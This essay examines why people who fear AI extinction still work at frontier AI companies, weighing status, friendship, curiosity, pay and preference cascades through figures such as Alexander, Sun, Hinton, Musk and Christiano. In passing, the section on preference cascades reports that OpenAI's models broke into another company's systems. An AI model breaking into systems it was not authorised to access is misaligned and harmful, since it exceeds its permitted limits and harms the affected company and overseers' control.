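Employees at frontier AI companies discuss the danger openly and then go back to work. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe researchers swapping estimates of the chance of doom around the water cooler, and say the habit has made an extraordinary risk feel normal. They compare this with anaesthesia, which killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 for more than two decades. There was little alarm because that rate seemed good by the standards of surgery. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the death rate about a hundredfold.

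The comparison supports the idea that a profession can get used to a risk it could reduce, but it doesn't show that AI researchers would behave differently if their colleagues looked frightened.

### The "fossil fuel community"

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the social side of AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" of oil companies and environmental activists. Exxon would work on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety. People from both would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

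Alexander wrote that two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two largest companies making AI more powerful. He also wrote that people who feared AI had helped found the leading companies and led investment in them.

If the two groups were opponents, an engineer who joined a frontier company would lose friends. Alexander suggested, more mildly, that people might "glare a little" at a friend who takes such a job instead of getting excited about how cool the project is. They might also lobby for rules that slow the industry down, as campaigners did with nuclear power.

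Alexander nevertheless advised against hostility. He argued that shaming AI companies would do most harm to those most responsive to it, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand the lead to companies that cared less. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He added that the companies funded good safety research, gave their safety teams the latest models, and might agree to common rules. Hostility might also lead most AI researchers, who were neutral or friendly towards safety, to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

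His argument depends on the dates, which he made up. He acknowledged that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra 30 years might transform safety research. The argument also depends on what the shamed employees do next. Hostility slows the race if they move to a university, but it may only change who wins if they move to a competitor.

Friendship could have made this conclusion attractive to people who would otherwise have had to show disapproval of their friends. That is no reason to reject it, since anyone can assess his points about shame and access without knowing who is friends with whom. But the shared social world does help explain people's behaviour. A worried young engineer could take a job in AI in 2022 and keep her friends, whereas in the oil industry she would have to choose between her activist friends and a job at Exxon.

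### Where "doomer" is an insult

Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" is one of the lowest-status labels a person can have among Silicon Valley's venture capitalists and start-up founders. Their groups disagree about a lot, but most believe that technological progress is good and has made everyone richer. They see a doomer as a pessimist who would have prevented the Industrial Revolution and left everyone working on farms.

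Sun also described "vice signalling", in which founders show off how little they care about appearing responsible. The start-up Mechanize says it will automate all human labour, and another, Cluely, used the slogan "Cheat on everything". She worries that impressionable young people see careful work as low status and choose other work.

Being called a doomer carries much less stigma inside the frontier companies, because many employees are doomers themselves. Sun said that other technical people respect technical safety research highly. Researchers who make models more powerful generally want those models to be aligned, and customers don't want to buy misaligned ones. Warnings from some of the field's most celebrated scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton, also reduce the stigma.

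People who worry about the dangers of AI may not be respected for it outside the companies. Sun said that journalists make fun of colleagues who take the risk of extinction seriously, and that senior people in the media have called reporters with AI safety fellowships shills for Anthropic. In Washington, critics on the political right have tied concern about AI to "woke" attempts to regulate technology.

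So a person who wants approval should behave differently depending on whose approval she wants.

| Whose approval | What costs her respect, on Sun's account | What she would do to gain it |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capitalists and start-up founders | Calling for slower progress | Build something fast and laugh at the danger |
| Technical staff at frontier companies | Little, if she does technical safety work | Take a safety job there and talk about the danger |
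| Journalists | Taking extinction seriously | Treat the companies' warnings as hype |
| Conservatives in Washington | Sounding like a "woke regulator" | Oppose new rules on AI |

When Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone, he embarrassed his employer just before it sold shares, but he probably didn't lose the respect of his colleagues. A start-up founder seeking venture capital would have risked much more by writing the same sentence.

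What earns respect also changes over time. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015 anyone who spoke seriously about superintelligence destroying the world got a puzzled look "that many humans fear worse than death". They suspect that some executives found a socially safer way to talk about it. Sam Altman, for example, said that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, which made him sound both visionary and unworried. They admit they are guessing what he was thinking.

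### Hinton and Musk on why they took part

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reports that in 2015 Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

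He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos and later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Joseph Rotblat's colleagues similarly told him they were curious whether the calculations would prove right.

Hinton's explanation is about as credible as a stated reason can be, because he acknowledged that he could have given respectable arguments and instead gave one that did him no credit. But at the time he thought human-level AI was many decades away, and the danger he described was political misuse, so he was not working on something he expected to kill everyone soon.

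By 2023 Hinton believed the danger was much closer, and he left Google at 75 so that he could speak about it freely. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. In 2015 he had given curiosity as his reason. That earlier answer is more credible as an account of his motive, because he gave it while he was still doing the research and had less to regret.

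Elon Musk said he would rather be a participant than a spectator. According to If Anyone Builds It, he added that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

Musk's wish to be alive to see it sounds like curiosity, but running a company makes more sense for someone who wants to take part. He could have just watched, as he had already tried to do by investing in DeepMind. Running a company also brings him money and control, though, and he may simply have been talking for effect. Alexander thought in 2022 that Musk helped found OpenAI simply because he tends to do cool-sounding things on impulse and regret them later. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that Musk is typical of the people who run or staff AI companies.

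Investors can feel the same attraction. Sun, who had been reading Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, said that DeepMind struggled to raise its first money because its founders had no product or business plan. Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund backed it because he thought an invention that would end all inventions would be, in Sun's words, "the coolest thing ever". Other venture capitalists, including Peter Thiel, thought the idea was crazy. Nosek can hardly have been seeking their respect, so this is a rare case in which fascination with the work conflicted with the pursuit of prestige.

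### What OpenAI's founders asked one another

In September 2017, OpenAI's leaders were negotiating over who would control a for-profit version of the company. Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit.

Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over the most powerful AI. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but he had shown in the negotiations that it mattered a great deal to him. He had also said he hated being a chief executive but needed to be one so that everyone would know he was in charge. OpenAI's founders had feared that Hassabis might use AI to become a dictator, and Sutskever said it made no sense to create a company in which Musk could become one instead.

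He then asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Altman's stated reasons had changed, he wrote, and it was hard to understand what was driving him. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" he asked. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.)

If Altman's reasons changed while his conclusion didn't, as Sutskever complained, the reasons probably weren't what led him to it. That makes the complaint more informative than a general accusation of ambition. The complaint that Musk wanted everyone to know he was in charge is also informative, because power over a company can serve safety, while wanting that power to be widely known looks more like a wish for status. Even so, a chief executive whom nobody recognises as the boss may find it hard to stop a dangerous project.

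The email was private and written at the time by people who knew both men well. But Sutskever and Brockman were also parties to the negotiation and would have gained from a different outcome. Brockman asked himself in his journal that year how he could make a billion dollars.

Sutskever also said that he and Brockman had wanted to work with Musk so much that they had been willing to give up shares and personal control, and to let him fire them easily. Part of their explanation was that they thought the mission had the best chance of success with Musk. It would also be natural for two young founders to want to work beside one of the most famous entrepreneurs in the world. Their willingness to give up shares suggests that money wasn't their main motive at that moment, but it doesn't show how much they were drawn by prestige and how much by belief in the mission.

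Musk answered that he had had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed themselves to staying.

### Scientists who accept less pay

If people value interesting work and the respect of other scientists, they should be willing to accept lower pay for them. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), using job offers to PhD biologists. Only some of the employers let their researchers publish and follow their own scientific interests.

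Comparing average salaries would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose Ann is offered $100,000 for a job where she can't publish and $90,000 for one where she can, while Ben, a weaker scientist, has only one offer, of $80,000 for a job where he can't publish. The average offer is $90,000 for both kinds of job, so scientists seem to give up no pay to publish, even though Ann would give up $10,000.

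Stern avoided this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person. Employers who offered more scientific freedom offered lower pay. He concluded that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for being able to do science.

His study can't show which part of the job the biologists accepted lower pay for. A biologist who publishes satisfies her curiosity, gains the respect of her field and becomes easier to employ later, so some of the pay she gives up may be an investment in her career. The biologists also weren't deciding whether to do work they considered dangerous.

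The result is hard to apply directly to frontier AI companies because they offer very high pay as well as fascinating problems and famous colleagues, so Omar doesn't have to give up money to get the other two. Some Anthropic staff did turn down more money for a particular team when they refused Meta's offers, though they may have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more. A better test would repeat Stern's method with AI researchers who have offers from both a frontier company and a trading firm. If they regularly accepted less from the frontier company, and shares didn't explain the difference, they must value the work or the people.

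Some evidence of attachment comes from Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026. They wrote that it "was much more than a job for us" and that they were immensely proud to have been part of the team. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes their account of the firing. People who have been fired have good reason to be bitter, so their affection is probably real. But they were also appealing to OpenAI's safety committee and its advisers, which gave them a reason to avoid sounding hostile to the company.

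Their attachment may have made it hard to leave, since an employee whose friends, sense of purpose and daily routine all come from one company loses them all at once when she resigns. It doesn't explain why they joined, because they could have formed it afterwards.

### The protest over Paul Christiano

Many safety researchers admire Christiano, and they were divided over his decision in September 2026 to join the OpenAI Foundation's board in the hope of reducing the risk. One researcher, who had once been affiliated with OpenAI, gave up his membership of Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where people from many AI safety organisations work side by side. He thought AI companies had captured the safety field, and that people in it had to be willing to say plainly what the companies were doing. He believed Christiano had committed himself to not speaking plainly about them by associating himself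 with OpenAI.

The researcher thought it best to leave because he believed that Christiano's outlook had influenced Constellation's strategy more than that of anyone else connected with it, and would continue to.

The protest fits Alexander's picture of one social world, since the protester was resigning from a community he shared with the people he was protesting against. It also suggests that this community was starting to split along the line Alexander had considered. Both sides of the dispute feared AI, and Christiano had just published his own warning about losing control of it.

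Other reactions depended on the job. One reader thought it unethical to do any technical work for OpenAI, because the company would use it to build more powerful models, but thought a seat on the safety committee was defensible. Another thought that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and give up much of their freedom to speak publicly, while others should stay independent and speak freely. A safety researcher who cares what such readers think could join OpenAI's board without losing their respect, but might lose some of it by taking Omar's job.

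The researcher who left Constellation gave up a place among his colleagues, which is evidence that he meant what he said. But this was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary, and people who share his view of the companies may think more highly of him now.

### Whether disapproval changes careers

Christiano lost the approval of some people he had worked with for years and stayed on the board. But he kept the approval of many others, so his case is weak evidence of what a person would do if everyone she respected opposed her choice. Nobody seems to have studied this among AI researchers. A useful study would follow people who get similar offers but whose friends have different opinions of the companies.

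Disapproval would have to be strong to keep someone out of the industry. The students in Robert Frank's study wanted an average of $24,000 more a year to write advertisements for cigarettes instead of for a cancer charity. Even if prices have doubled since then, that is only $48,000. Omar would earn $1 million more at a frontier company than anywhere else, so he would probably put up with mild social disapproval.

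It takes much less to move someone between two companies that pay about the same. A friend's opinion could easily be enough, and Jacob Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because Anthropic seemed to take safety more seriously. If that is the usual effect, social pressure more often determines which company worried people work for than whether they work on frontier AI at all. Companies would still have a reason to look responsible.

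Approval can also change quickly. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which each person joins in only after enough others have. Suppose a company has 100 worried employees. The first will speak publicly on her own, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If the second employee instead needs two others to go first, only the first employee speaks, although the two groups have almost identical opinions.

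*AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026), the newsletter Zvi Mowshowitz wrote after Coxon's resignation, takes its title from the usual name for this process. He thought it was becoming acceptable to say aloud what many insiders had been thinking. Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke out soon after Coxon. But more than 1,000 employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and everybody had a new reason to worry because OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. People may have spoken out because it had become safer or because they were more frightened, and the timing fits both explanations.

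If there was a cascade, the silence of AI company employees before September is weak evidence that they were unworried. Their later statements are also weaker evidence of courage, because each one made the next easier.

### An explanation that fits everything

The main objection to explaining behaviour by status is that status can explain whatever a person does. Someone could say that Hubinger stays at Anthropic because he enjoys leading a famous team, and that Coxon leaves because he enjoys an audience of 115 million. Christiano accepted a prestigious board seat, but if he had refused it, people could have said that he wanted to look incorruptible.

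Suppose people who want status and people who don't are both 50% likely to resign and 50% likely to stay. The ratio used earlier is then one, so the choice is no evidence for or against status as the motive, even if someone later explains the choice that way.

We can avoid this by saying in advance whose respect matters to the person and what would earn it. Suppose Ruth cares most about the respect of her old university friends, who now think working at a frontier company is shameful. If she chooses her job to earn respect, we should expect her to leave. If she stays, that counts against the explanation, and it isn't fair to answer that she must have wanted her colleagues' respect all along.

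Several kinds of behaviour would be evidence against prestige in particular as a motive. A person might take work that she can never talk about, or leave an admired job for an obscure one without announcing it. She might sign a letter anonymously, as about a quarter of the first signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did, although some of them may have told their friends. Or she might have started when the work earned little respect. People who worked on superintelligence in 2010 mostly met with puzzlement, so general prestige can't explain their choice, even if a small circle of fellow believers admired them.

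If someone keeps the same job after all her friends on the team have left, belonging seems unlikely to be her motive. Curiosity also seems unlikely if she never reads the results of the experiments she helps to run. A man who says he wants to take part in history but would happily switch to a better-paid job in online advertising probably doesn't care much about taking part in history.

### The critics' motives

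People who explain away the insiders' arguments in this way can have their own arguments explained away too. A campaigner against AI companies also has friends who share her opinions, an audience that rewards strong statements, and a reputation that would suffer if she changed her mind. Owen Cotton-Barratt told Elmore that pressure to keep quiet seemed to him a bigger problem for people who want jobs in AI policy than for those who deal with frontier companies. If Sun is right about journalists, those who dismiss the risk of extinction as hype may be protecting themselves from ridicule.

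In a September 2026 opinion piece for The New York Times, the writer Cal Newport dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz gives a hostile account of the piece in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, saying that Newport traced the fear to Yudkowsky's influence and described the people involved as weird, melodramatic and egomaniacal, but never explained what was wrong with their arguments. If that is accurate, Newport made the same mistake as someone who rejects Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic because Carlsmith has friends there.

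Campaigners have also fallen out over this. PauseAI Global, which wants a pause in AI development, withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US, a separate organisation, and said that attacking people's character violated its commitment to nonviolence. Mowshowitz, whom Elmore has criticised personally, understood the decision but thought some criticism of people's character was appropriate.

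He has a point, because motives matter more for some claims than for others. Readers can check Elmore's claim that worried employees have no influence against what has happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, without knowing anything about her. But when an employee says that her colleagues are careful people who would stop in time, outsiders mostly have to take her word for it, and they can reasonably ask whether those colleagues are also her friends.
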